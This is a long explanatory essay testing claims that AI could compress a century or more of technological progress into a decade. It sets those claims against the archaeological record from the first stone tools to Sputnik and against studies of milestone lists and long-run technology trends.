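# From stone tools to satellites: how fast technology has advanced, and whether AI could compress comparable change into decades

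## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

Humans and their ancestors have made tools for about 3.3 million years. For nearly all of that time, technology changed so slowly that people used the same kinds of tools all their lives. It has changed much faster in the last century or so. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and it lasted less than a minute. Astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, and many people lived to see both. Those 66 years are about one fifty-thousandth of the time since the oldest known stone tools were made.

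Several researchers and technology executives now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up invention again. A common form of the argument, the century-in-a-decade claim, is that AI would bring as much technological progress in ten years as the last hundred years brought. A history that starts with stone tools also suggests a much bigger claim, the whole-history claim, that AI would bring within decades a change as large as everything from those tools to the first satellites. The two claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for the smaller one may do little to support the bigger one.

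The argument for both has four steps. First, intelligence drives invention. Second, AI could supply far more intelligence than the world's researchers do now, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program that does research. Third, this added intelligence would speed up invention. Fourth, the world would then change at the new pace. A reader can accept any of these steps and doubt the next. Someone might agree that intelligence matters but doubt that AI will ever do a scientist's whole job. Someone else might accept that too, but point out that a cleverer experimenter can't make cells in a dish divide faster, or expect many discoveries that hospitals and factories then take decades to adopt.

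### Who claims what

Max Roser, the economist who founded Our World in Data, makes a simple version of the argument in *Technology over the long run* (2023). He calls intelligence "the main driver of innovation itself" and reasons that if artificial intelligence joins human intelligence in driving it, change that now takes decades might take "just a year", possibly less. He discusses technologies that people use, such as smartphones and antibiotics, so his claim covers changes in daily life as well as discovery. Two or three decades of change in a year would be a twenty- or thirtyfold speed-up. But Roser gives no model for the one-year figure and hedges it with "if" and "might", so it works better as an illustration than as a forecast.

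In a note to that passage, Roser links the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who coined the name "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. The term refers to AI that does the work of research and development itself, which would speed up discovery and invention. It does not specify by how much, and any such acceleration depends on whether such a system comes to exist.

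The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, put a number on it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine everything that science, scholarship and engineering would produce by 2125 at roughly the pace of the last hundred years, and then to imagine all of it arriving in ten. Their condition is AI that can stand in for human researchers. They think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades. If developers then keep scaling AI up, with no collective agreement to slow down, they judge a century of progress in a decade, "or far more", to be more likely than not. A model of how research effort turns into new ideas stands behind that judgement. (The wording wobbles a little: their abstract has the century passing in "just a few years".)

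To show what a tenfold speed-up would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. Each event's new date comes from dividing the time since the start of 1925 by ten. The Moon landing, which came about 44 and a half years in, now comes after four and a half years, in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb around 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

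People don't think ten times faster because their technology advances ten times faster. If they did, and everything else sped up with them, only the dates would differ. So the two authors offer another picture, in which the hundred years take their normal time but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that discoveries and technologies will speed up while deliberation and the schedules of institutions mostly won't.

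The century of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is an average across fields, which matters to anyone who wants to test it. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. On their account, the claim might come true even if medicine made no progress at all.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he extends the prediction to neuroscience. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days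 or weeks at a time, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His claim and the Forethought one both involve a factor of ten but have little else in common, so either could be false even if the other were true.

Amodei bases his tenfold figure on a guess about major discoveries in biology, which are often broad new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He reckons that biologists make about one a year, and that these few discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He is even open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years in one, although a thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold rate. The two cases differ because experiments and new equipment need several rounds, each with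 a delay that no amount of intelligence removes. A single year leaves little room for those rounds, whereas ten years leave room for a fair number, with many projects running side by side.

Amodei also goes further than MacAskill and Moorhouse in predicting what will reach patients. He expects treatments in use that eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to draw up this list. He also runs a company that sells the technology, and he concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up its benefits.

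In 2026 Amodei kept the forecast but changed much of what he said around it. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he noted that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process, and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" that process. At that speed, a drug that entered the process in the third year of a ten-year window would reach patients at about the end of the window.

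In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He did not mention waiting for powerful AI to arrive first, so he seemed to be counting from the time of writing. He also called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, because AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again described extraordinary potential benefits and proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. He is now campaigning for the kind of agreement to slow down that MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out of their default path.

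Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made a far larger numerical claim much earlier. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that technology as a whole would make roughly 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the 2001 rate. He expected machine intelligence to carry the trend forward, but he got the number by extrapolation. He inferred, partly from a chart of historical milestones, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and assumed that it would keep doing so.

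The sum can be reproduced by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade of the century, at twice the rate of the year 2000, brings 20 years' worth of progress. The second, at four times that rate, brings 40, and the last, at 1,024 times, brings 10,240. The ten decades together come to 20,460 years. Half the total falls in the final decade, so most of the claim can't be tested yet. The early part can be, because on this schedule the first 25 years of the century should already have brought 100 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

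### Doubling times and growth curves

Kurzweil's calculation depends on doubling, as does much of the argument about AI and growth. A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. At 3% growth a year, that is about 23 years.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, which keeps the doubling time constant too. At 3% a year, 100 becomes 200 after about 23 years, 400 after 47 and 800 after 70. Kurzweil's totals are enormous, but the progress he describes is only exponential, because its doubling time stays fixed at ten years.

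In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before. Suppose a quantity doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on. All the doublings, however many, fit inside 40 years, and the curve approaches infinity at that date. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to end at some point.

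Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI might qualify if it produced the sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year that Amodei thinks may be possible. At those rates, an economy doubles every four to seven years.

### How large is a "comparable" change?

Dividing the years of progress by the calendar time gives the speed-up that each version requires. Karnofsky's has no figure to divide.

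| Version | What speeds up | Years of progress | Calendar time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roser | Technological change, daily life included | "Decades" (say 20–30) | 1 year | 20–30 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Science, ideas and technology, averaged over fields | 100 | 10 years | 10 times |
| Amodei | Biology, medicine, neuroscience | 50–100 | 5–10 years | About 10 times |
| Kurzweil | Technology as a whole | 20,000 | 100 years | 200 times on average |
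| Whole-history claim | Everything since the first stone tools | 3.3 million | 30 years | 110,000 times |

By this arithmetic, the whole-history claim is 11,000 times as strong as the century-in-a-decade claim, and none of the writers in the table defends a figure anywhere near it. But the last row isn't really comparable with the others. The rows above it count years at a modern rate of progress, whereas it counts calendar years, most of which brought almost no new technology. When Roser drew the history of technology on a linear timeline, he found that "most of the timeline is almost empty". About 70% of it lies between the first stone tools and the earliest secure evidence of controlled fire. AI would not need that much time to match the progress made in those years.

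What counts as "a change as large as the whole story so far" depends heavily on how a writer measures it. In an invented example, an index of technological capability stood at 1 with the first stone tools, has doubled twenty times to reach about a million today, and now doubles every 25 years. If "as large" means adding as much again, the next 25 years will do it without any help from AI, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth. If it means multiplying by a million again, the index needs twenty more doublings, which would take 500 years at the present pace. Fitting those into thirty years would require progress about seventeen times faster, sustained for the whole period.

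The same claim about the future can therefore imply no acceleration, a seventeenfold acceleration, or a 110,000-fold one. The multiplying sense seems the fairest reading, because the adding sense makes the claim true of any steadily growing technology, and the calendar sense counts many millennia in which little changed toward what AI must match. Even in the multiplying sense, on these made-up numbers, the claim requires five times as much progress as the century-in-a-decade claim.

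## How long did each step take, from the first stone tools to satellites?

That index was invented because no real one runs from stone tools to satellites, but archaeologists and historians can supply dates. The table below lists thirteen steps, the time from each one to the next, and that time as a share of the full 3.3 million years. The dates for stone tools and fire come from the archaeologist Alastair Key's (2026) review of the African evidence, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. (Hominins are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the line that led to chimpanzees.) The dates from farming onwards are the usual textbook ones, rounded.

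| Step | Date | Time until the next step | Share of the whole span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools (Lomekwi 3, Kenya) | 3.3 million years ago | 400,000 years | 12% |
| Oldowan flakes | 2.9 million years ago | 1.14 million years | 35% |
| Acheulean hand-axes | 1.76 million years ago | 980,000 years | 30% |
| Certain use of fire | 780,000 years ago | 460,000 years | 14% |
| Prepared-core flaking | 320,000 years ago | 308,000 years | 9% |
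| Farming | 12,000 years ago | 5,000 years | 0.15% |
| Copper smelting | 7,000 years ago | 1,700 years | 0.05% |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | 4,000 years | 0.12% |
| Printing | About AD 700 | 1,000 years | 0.03% |
| Steam engine | 1712 | 88 years | 0.003% |
| Electric battery | 1800 | 103 years | 0.003% |
| Powered flight | 1903 | 54 years | 0.002% |
| First satellite (Sputnik) | 1957 | | |

Farming and everything after it fall in the last 0.4% of the span, and everything since 1800 falls in the last 0.01%. Better dates would hardly change these shares. If farming turned out to be a thousand years older, the first share would rise by 0.03 percentage points.

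The early intervals are much less certain, because the oldest known tool of a given kind is rarely the first one made. Until 2015, the oldest known flaked stone tools were 2.6 million years old. The finds at Lomekwi 3 then moved that date back 700,000 years, to 3.3 million years ago. The added time is nearly sixty times as long as people have farmed. Key estimates from the spacing of the oldest known sites that flaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Hominins may have used sharp edges even earlier, either on naturally broken stones or on splinters of bone.

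### Making a sharp edge

All the stone techniques in the table depend on how fine-grained stone breaks. Flint and chalcedony break a little like glass, so a hard blow near an edge splits off a thin piece sharp enough to cut hide and meat. Archaeologists call the thin piece a flake and the stone it came from a core.

At Lomekwi 3, toolmakers made flakes more than 10 cm long by resting a large stone on an anvil and hitting it with another. They probably also used heavy stones to pound food. In *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025) describe the cores there as extraordinarily large, with few flaked surfaces and a lot of battering. They regard this as a different technology from the Oldowan, the flake-making tradition that came next. Key is less sure that the two are separate. He estimates that the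 Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, so Lomekwi 3 might belong to it. If it does, the 400,000-year interval in the table would disappear.

Oldowan toolmakers held the core in one hand and struck it with a hammerstone in the other. They could turn the core, which gave them more control over where each blow landed. The oldest known Oldowan tools, from Nyayanga in Kenya, are about 2.9 million years old. At Namorotukunan, a slightly younger site in northern Kenya, Braun and colleagues found that sharp flakes and fragments made up 79% to 94% of the pieces, depending on the layer, so the toolmakers probably wanted sharp edges. They also favored chalcedony, which breaks predictably and is far more common among the pieces than in the nearby gravel. Cut marks on a few animal bones show that they used some of the edges to cut up animals.

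### A million years of similar tools

The Oldowan lasted for more than a million years. Each generation may have learned flaking from the one before. But flaking might also be simple enough for hominins to forget and rediscover, in which case the Oldowan would be a series of short, separate traditions with similar tools.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for signs that stone toolmaking had ever died out. They assembled 91 reliably dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found only four noticeable gaps in the sequence, each about 90,000 to 180,000 years long. They then ran a statistical test on 25 of the sites. It compares the site on one side of a gap with the five or ten nearest in time on the other side, and calculates how likely a gap that large would be if one continuous process had produced all of them. A probability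 below 5% would have counted as a sign of a break. To allow for dating errors, they repeated the test 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from around each site's estimated age.

No result fell below about 7%, so Key and colleagues found no evidence in the dates that hominins had lost the skill. They combined this with earlier studies to infer that somebody in Africa was always making stone tools between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago.

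This does not prove continuity, because with so few sites to compare, only an enormous gap would stand out. The skill could have disappeared for a thousand generations without leaving a noticeable gap. Key and colleagues accept that particular groups may have lost it. They also leave open the possibility that hominins routinely forgot how to make flakes and reinvented the method, since frequent reinvention would scatter sites through time in much the same way as teaching would. They think learning from others is more likely, partly because the tools are so alike and partly because of experiments and studies of living primates. If they are wrong, toolmaking knowledge may not have built up at all for more than a million years.

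The stone tools found at Namorotukunan, in Kenya's part of the Turkana Basin, changed little over about 300,000 years. (Key and colleagues mistakenly place the site in Ethiopia.) Braun and colleagues excavated 1,290 stone artefacts there from three layers, which they date to about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago. That span is 25 times as long as the history of farming. The local climate became much drier over that time. They estimate that yearly rainfall fell from around 855 mm in the older sediments to under 300 mm. Yet in all three layers the toolmakers chose the same kind of stone and flaked it in much the same way. Well over 100,000 years separate each layer from the next, so we can't tell from them whether toolmaking stopped in between.

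Some of this sameness may come from the labels. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, the archaeologist Jonathan Paige (2022) points out that researchers have never systematically defined "Oldowan" and "Acheulean", and that such broad categories hide differences between sites. At Lokalalei 2C in Kenya, for instance, toolmakers were flaking stone with unusual skill about 2.3 million years ago. So the 1.14 million years in the table is the time between two labels, during which smaller improvements appeared and disappeared.

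### Hand-axes, fire and prepared cores

Acheulean toolmakers, from about 1.76 million years ago, flaked a stone on both faces until the two surfaces met in a long cutting edge. The best-known result is the hand-axe, often shaped like a teardrop. They also learned to strike off flakes more than 10 cm long and turn those into tools. Oldowan toolmakers mostly wanted the flakes, whereas Acheulean toolmakers often wanted the stone that remained. The finished tools were large and heavy enough for big jobs.

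The use of fire is harder to date than stone tools, because lightning also starts fires and ash blows away. Key lists possible use of fire between 1.5 and 1.0 million years ago and certain use by 780,000 years ago. Using the 780,000-year date raises the share of the span before fire use from 70%, on Roser's timeline, to 76%.

A group could use fire for weeks without knowing how to make it, by carrying burning wood from a wildfire and feeding the flames. In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported signs of fire-making about 400,000 years ago at Barnham, in eastern England. They found baked earth, hand-axes cracked by heat, and two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. Until then, the oldest known evidence of fire-making, from northern France, was only about 50,000 years old. Such finds are rare, so fire-making may be much older than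 the Barnham evidence.

In prepared-core flaking, the toolmaker does most of the work before striking off the flake. They trim a core all round until one face bulges like a tortoise's shell, then hit it at a chosen point so that a single flake comes off with roughly the intended size and shape. An ordinary core also yields sharp edges, but the toolmaker has less control over the flake's shape. The best-known version of prepared-core flaking is the Levallois technique. The flake could serve as a scraper, a knife or the end of a spear, according to a 2024 Courthouse News article.

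The date of this step depends partly on what counts as a prepared core. Key finds Levallois flaking in South Africa and Kenya from 320,000 to 280,000 years ago, but similar methods for making hand-axe blanks by 400,000 years ago, and standardised production of large flakes from Victoria West cores about 900,000 years ago. If Victoria West cores count, prepared cores come before the certain use of fire, and two rows of the table swap places. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, on the site of Jaljulia in Israel, attributes some of the apparent variation between sites to research groups defining "prepared cores" differently.

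Toolmakers in this period also began to attach stone to wood, which archaeologists call hafting. To make a hafted spear or hammer, they had to prepare the parts separately and then join them, often with an adhesive. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites hafting as a skill that is extremely difficult to learn just by watching, so it may be evidence that people were now accumulating knowledge over generations.

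### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Knowledge that builds up in this way, beyond what one person could invent alone, is called cumulative culture. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to find out when hominins came to depend on it. They counted the steps in published descriptions of how ancient toolmakers worked. According to ScienceAlert, their sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites across Africa, Eurasia, Oceania and the Americas.

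They called a step a "procedural unit". Paige's earlier dissertation lists 33, including turning the core, using a soft hammer, heating the stone so that it flakes better, and grinding an edge. Each unit counts once, no matter how often the toolmaker repeats it. A tool that takes a hundred blows can therefore score lower than one that takes twenty, if the twenty involve more kinds of action. Paige compares the count to the number of steps in a recipe, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

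A count means little without some idea of how complicated a tool can get when nobody inherits any know-how. Paige and Perreault estimated this from the tools of other primates and from experiments, some with people who had never worked stone. The dissertation gives the details for three such cases:

- Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which makes two units. Paige also counts two units at Lomekwi 3.
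- In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, a skilled flaker struck suitable edges in random order, with no plan for the final shape. Some of the results looked like hand-axes, and one looked like a prepared core. The longest sequence came to five units.
- Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes to fish for termites. They split a stem, fray its end with their teeth, separate the fibres, clip it to length and strip off the leaves. They also renew a worn tip, which brings the total to six.

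Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used between two and four units. From then until about 600,000 years ago they used up to seven, at or just above what chimpanzees and random flaking can reach. After that the count rose quickly. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a range of 5 to 18 units for the later period, so people kept making some simple tools alongside the complicated ones. The most elaborate tool, a blade from Finland about 10,000 years old, took 18 or 19 units, depending on the account.

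Paige and Perreault infer that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Tools had become too complicated for one person to work out in a lifetime, so toolmakers must have learned much of the method from earlier generations. That is early enough that Neanderthals and modern humans may both have got the habit from a common ancestor. Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps to make, which fits that idea.

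The date is less certain than the counts. In his dissertation, Paige had used 56 sequences and much the same method to conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. His main evidence was a site in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, where toolmakers used seven units, one more than the termite probe needs. In the later paper, he and Perreault found that tools became significantly more complex than the comparison cases only after about 600,000 years ago. Two reasonable readings of similar data therefore differ by more than a million years, depending on how much weight one extra unit is given.

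The dissertation also had only 12 sequences older than about 800,000 years. A small sample is less likely to include an exceptional tool, which could make the rise in the maximum look steeper than it was. The small sample doesn't explain why the median doubled, from 5 units before that date to 10 in the period that followed. But Paige warned that the timing of any sudden speed-up was uncertain, because of dating errors and the larger number of sites from the last million years.

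Even simple tools may have required some teaching. Paige cites an experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues in which modern people found it hard to make basic flakes unless someone showed them how, and did better still when someone explained. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) listed 103 cultural traits that appeared during the Palaeolithic, the long period before farming, and assessed what kind of learning would keep each one going. They concluded that hominins could explain things openly to one another, perhaps with both gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago. This agrees reassuringly with Paige and Perreault, although both teams depend on much the same surviving objects.

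The step count is one of the few measures that cover almost the whole period. It rose from 2 units to 18, a ninefold increase, or about three doublings in 3.3 million years. This surprisingly modest increase should not be compared directly with modern growth figures, because stone tools were close to their maximum about 10,000 years ago and most later progress happened in other materials, which the count leaves out.

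### Wood, fibre and everything else that rots

Stone dominates the early archaeological record because it lasts. Wood, hide, plant fibre and glue usually rot within a few years unless they end up somewhere wet, frozen or very dry. If a hominin owned one hand-axe and twenty wooden or woven things, archaeologists would probably find only the hand-axe.

The few bone and wooden objects that survive suggest how much is missing. Key puts the systematic making of bone tools at 1.5 million years ago and barbed bone points at 800,000. Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures survive from at least 400,000 years ago. Key thinks spears may be far older, because *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago, had a shoulder much better suited to throwing than its predecessors. He calls this conjecture, and no spear that old has been found to confirm it. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural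 evolution at the University of Exeter, similarly told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have been products of cumulative culture well before 600,000 years ago.

Paige and Perreault acknowledge this too, writing that early hominins may have had complex behaviours that are "archaeologically invisible". Their date is therefore the latest that cumulative culture could have started, and it could have started much earlier. Even a surviving stone tool may not show every step used to make it. According to a historical account that Paige cites, Hawaiian craftsmen soaked the blanks for their stone adzes in medicinal water to make them flake better, which an archaeologist could not tell from the finished adze.

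These losses also affect how fast change appears to have happened. Older objects have had longer to decay, so a steady flow of inventions would look like a slow start followed by a rush. Colagè and d'Errico discuss ways of correcting for this. They cite one test of the sharp rise in symbolic objects after about 45,000 years ago, which found that the rise was real and that decay couldn't explain it. But they also cite work on present-day African foragers, whose rich symbolic lives may leave very little for future archaeologists to find.

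If more evidence had survived, the early part of the table would have more rows, perhaps dozens more, and the gaps between them would be shorter. The 103 traits on the list, spread evenly over the time before farming, would appear about once every 32,000 years, whereas the five steps in the table are hundreds of thousands of years apart. But even 32,000 years is longer than the time from the first farms to Sputnik.

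### From farms to Sputnik

The later steps are easier to date, though the dates still depend on what counts as the step. People in the Middle East began to grow crops and keep animals about 12,000 years ago, and people in several other regions later did so independently. Farming let many more people live in one place and store food.

Metalworkers at first hammered lumps of natural copper into shape. By about 7,000 years ago, some had learned to smelt ore, heating it until it released its metal. They could melt, cast and reuse this metal, whereas a broken hand-axe could only be reworked into a smaller tool. Writing began in Mesopotamia around 3300 BC, largely to keep accounts, and let people store information outside their memories.

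Printers in China were pressing inked wooden blocks onto paper by about AD 700, some 750 years before Johannes Gutenberg built his press with movable metal type. If the table used Gutenberg's date, about 1450, the time from printing to the steam engine would be about 260 years instead of about 1,000.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. It turned heat into motion, so burning coal could do work that had needed muscle, wind or falling water. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 provided the first steady electric current, but very few people used electricity until power stations opened in the 1880s. If electricity is dated to 1882 instead of 1800, the interval before it grows from 88 years to 170, and the interval after it falls from 103 years to 21. The choice of dates therefore affects how smoothly the intervals shrink. Even with the dates in the table, they don't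 shrink steadily, since the 4,000 years between writing and printing are more than twice as long as the interval before them.

The steps get much closer together over time, whichever dates are used. Before farming, the steps in the table are hundreds of thousands of years apart. From farming to the steam engine they are one to five thousand years apart, and after that about a century or less. A list like this could exaggerate the speed-up by including more of what is recent and familiar.

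The last interval in the table is the shortest. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, not quite 54 years after the Wright brothers' flight. The satellite was a polished metal sphere 58 cm across, with a radio transmitter that sent out beeps for about three weeks, until its batteries ran down.

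## Has technology really sped up, or do the charts make it look so?

The thirteen steps from Lomekwi to Sputnik come increasingly close together, but the choice of steps could explain some or all of that pattern. This matters for the argument about AI because forecasts that extend the trend depend on it being real.

### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Each dot stands for a milestone, such as the first stone tools or the printing press. Its horizontal position gives the time since the event, and its height gives the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the years by ten, and billions of years fit on the same page as a decade. The dots lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil had already attributed such a pattern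 to feedback in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), arguing that people use the tools from one round of invention to make the next, so each round takes less time.

The chart combines fifteen lists of milestones, but the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the lists for his own research, considers them much weaker support than their number suggests. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, points out that only one of them, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, gave dates for the whole period since the big bang. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another list without dates, and Modis filled them in himself. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

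Better lists might not help, because some of the slope is unavoidable. Every event on a list has already happened, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age. Among the thirteen steps from Lomekwi to Sputnik, the gaps range from 54 years to 1.14 million years, but each is between 12% and 96% of the age of the step it follows.

A hypothetical example shows how the line can mislead. Suppose one country has always made one important invention a year, while another made ten a year until 400 years ago and one a year since. Historians in both countries remember the recent past better, so they list one invention from 3,200 years ago, one from 1,600, one from 800, and so on, halving the age each time.

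| Listed invention | Time until the next listed one | Inventions really made in that time, steady country | Inventions really made in that time, slowing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 years ago | 1,600 years | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 1,600 years ago | 800 years | 800 | 8,000 |
| 800 years ago | 400 years | 400 | 4,000 |
| 400 years ago | 200 years | 200 | 200 |
| 200 years ago | 100 years | 100 | 100 |
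| 100 years ago | 50 years | 50 | 50 |

The pace of invention never changed in the steady country and fell by nine-tenths in the slowing one. Yet in both it seems to have become 32 times faster, because the gap is always half the age and the dots fall on the same straight line. Any list that thins out in proportion to age has this shape. It has as many entries between 100 and 200 years ago as between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, whatever people were really inventing. A real speed-up could also produce the line, so we can't tell from the line whether one happened.

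The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern and raised the same doubt about it. His paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007) matches the main chapters of human history to dates that keep halving their distance from about 2040. Modern humans spread from Africa about 41,000 years before that date, farming began 10,000 years before it, and writing 5,000. The series continues to the first spacecraft and commercial computers, 80 years before it. Some of the fit comes from entries that cover a wide span of time. The one for about 1400 includes both the Mongol Empire, which was at its largest in the late 1200s, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. Schmidhuber also admits a personal interest in the date, since he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see 2040. He suggests that societies may give equal space in their history books to longer and longer stretches of time as they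 go further back, much as the historians in the example do.

If memory produces the line, it should lead to the present no matter when someone draws it. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, makes this point about Kurzweil's chart. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the explosion of change it seemed to predict was already due. Kelly argues that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have expected the explosion in 1800. Lists compiled around 1800 would be a good test. If change is converging on 2040, the most recent events on those lists should be centuries apart, but if memory is responsible, they should be only a few years apart.

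Modis has had similar doubts about his own data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls a woman telling him that he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years, and wrote that fading memory alone could explain the crowding. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) is less worried, because people can be expected to remember a handful of supremely important events, and because his results depend mostly on events since the Renaissance, which happened too recently for people to have forgotten much.

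This is a fair answer, but Modis's method has another problem. He sorted 128 milestones, 25 of them supplied by ChatGPT, into periods that he made longer the further back they went, and then took one date from each cluster. Events picked this way will tend to be further apart the further back they are, because the periods themselves are longer.

Forecasts are a harder test. In 2012, Modis fitted an exponential curve to an earlier version of his list. It predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022, which didn't happen. He preferred a curve on which change peaks and then slows down, and that curve put the next milestone in 2033. He now says it came in 2023, with AI, 28 years after the previous milestone, the internet. The exponential curve had predicted a gap of 14 years, and his preferred curve 38. Neither did well, and the result depends on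 who chooses the milestones. If Modis had counted the smartphone, the exponential curve's first prediction would have looked quite good.

### Steady improvement at very different speeds

Researchers can avoid choosing events by measuring performance instead. They record what a technology costs, or how well it works, year after year.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several rules for predicting later costs from earlier ones, using data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The best rule linked cost to the number of units already made, but a simpler rule, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did almost as well. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond modelled each technology's cost as a steady trend with random shocks,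 and used the model to estimate how far wrong a forecast was likely to be.

Christopher Magee and colleagues reached a similar result in *Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance* (2016). Exponential curves fitted all 28 fields they studied, but yearly improvement ranged from about 3% to 65%. At these rates, performance doubles in about 17 months in the fastest field and 23 years in the slowest.

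Acceleration here means a rising proportional rate of improvement, so steady exponential growth doesn't qualify. Imagine a battery that stores 100 units of energy and improves by 7% a year. Engineers add 7 units in the first year and about 14 a year a decade later, but the rate is still 7%. Kurzweil would count the growing gains as acceleration, but the curve gives no reason to expect that 7% will ever become 70%. The century-in-a-decade claim requires ten years of progress every year, so the battery would have to improve by about 97% a year, which would be a break from the trend.

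Computing is the main exception. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues confirmed the general pattern in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They tested six long series of data on storing, moving and processing information, and found that all six were consistent with shrinking doubling times but not with steady exponential growth.

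Overall progress can also speed up even if each technology improves at a constant rate. When people replace a technology that improves by 3% a year with one that improves by 30%, as they did when they switched from film to digital cameras, the average rate rises. It stops rising once the faster technologies have replaced all the slower ones they can.

No performance curve can rise forever. Modis argues that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. By his calculation, the two differ by only 15% when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, so even a good exponential fit is weak evidence of how much growth remains. Kurzweil replies that when one method reaches its limit, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Predictions of the ceiling can also be wrong. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European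 Union to pause at 33% of the population, but it passed that level without pausing.

### The jump in explosives

Occasionally a technology improves so suddenly that its earlier record is no guide. Katja Grace (2015), who studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found her most extreme case in explosives. The weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s. A decade later, after physicists had built the atomic bomb, the same weight could blow up about nine thousand.

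Grace converts this jump into years by counting doublings. Explosives had doubled in power for their weight fewer than two times in 1,100 years, so each doubling took at least 550 years. Nuclear weapons then brought more than eleven doublings at once, or roughly 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Counting stumps instead of doublings gives a far larger figure. Explosives had gained about two stumps in 1,100 years, and at that rate the next nine thousand would have taken about five million years.

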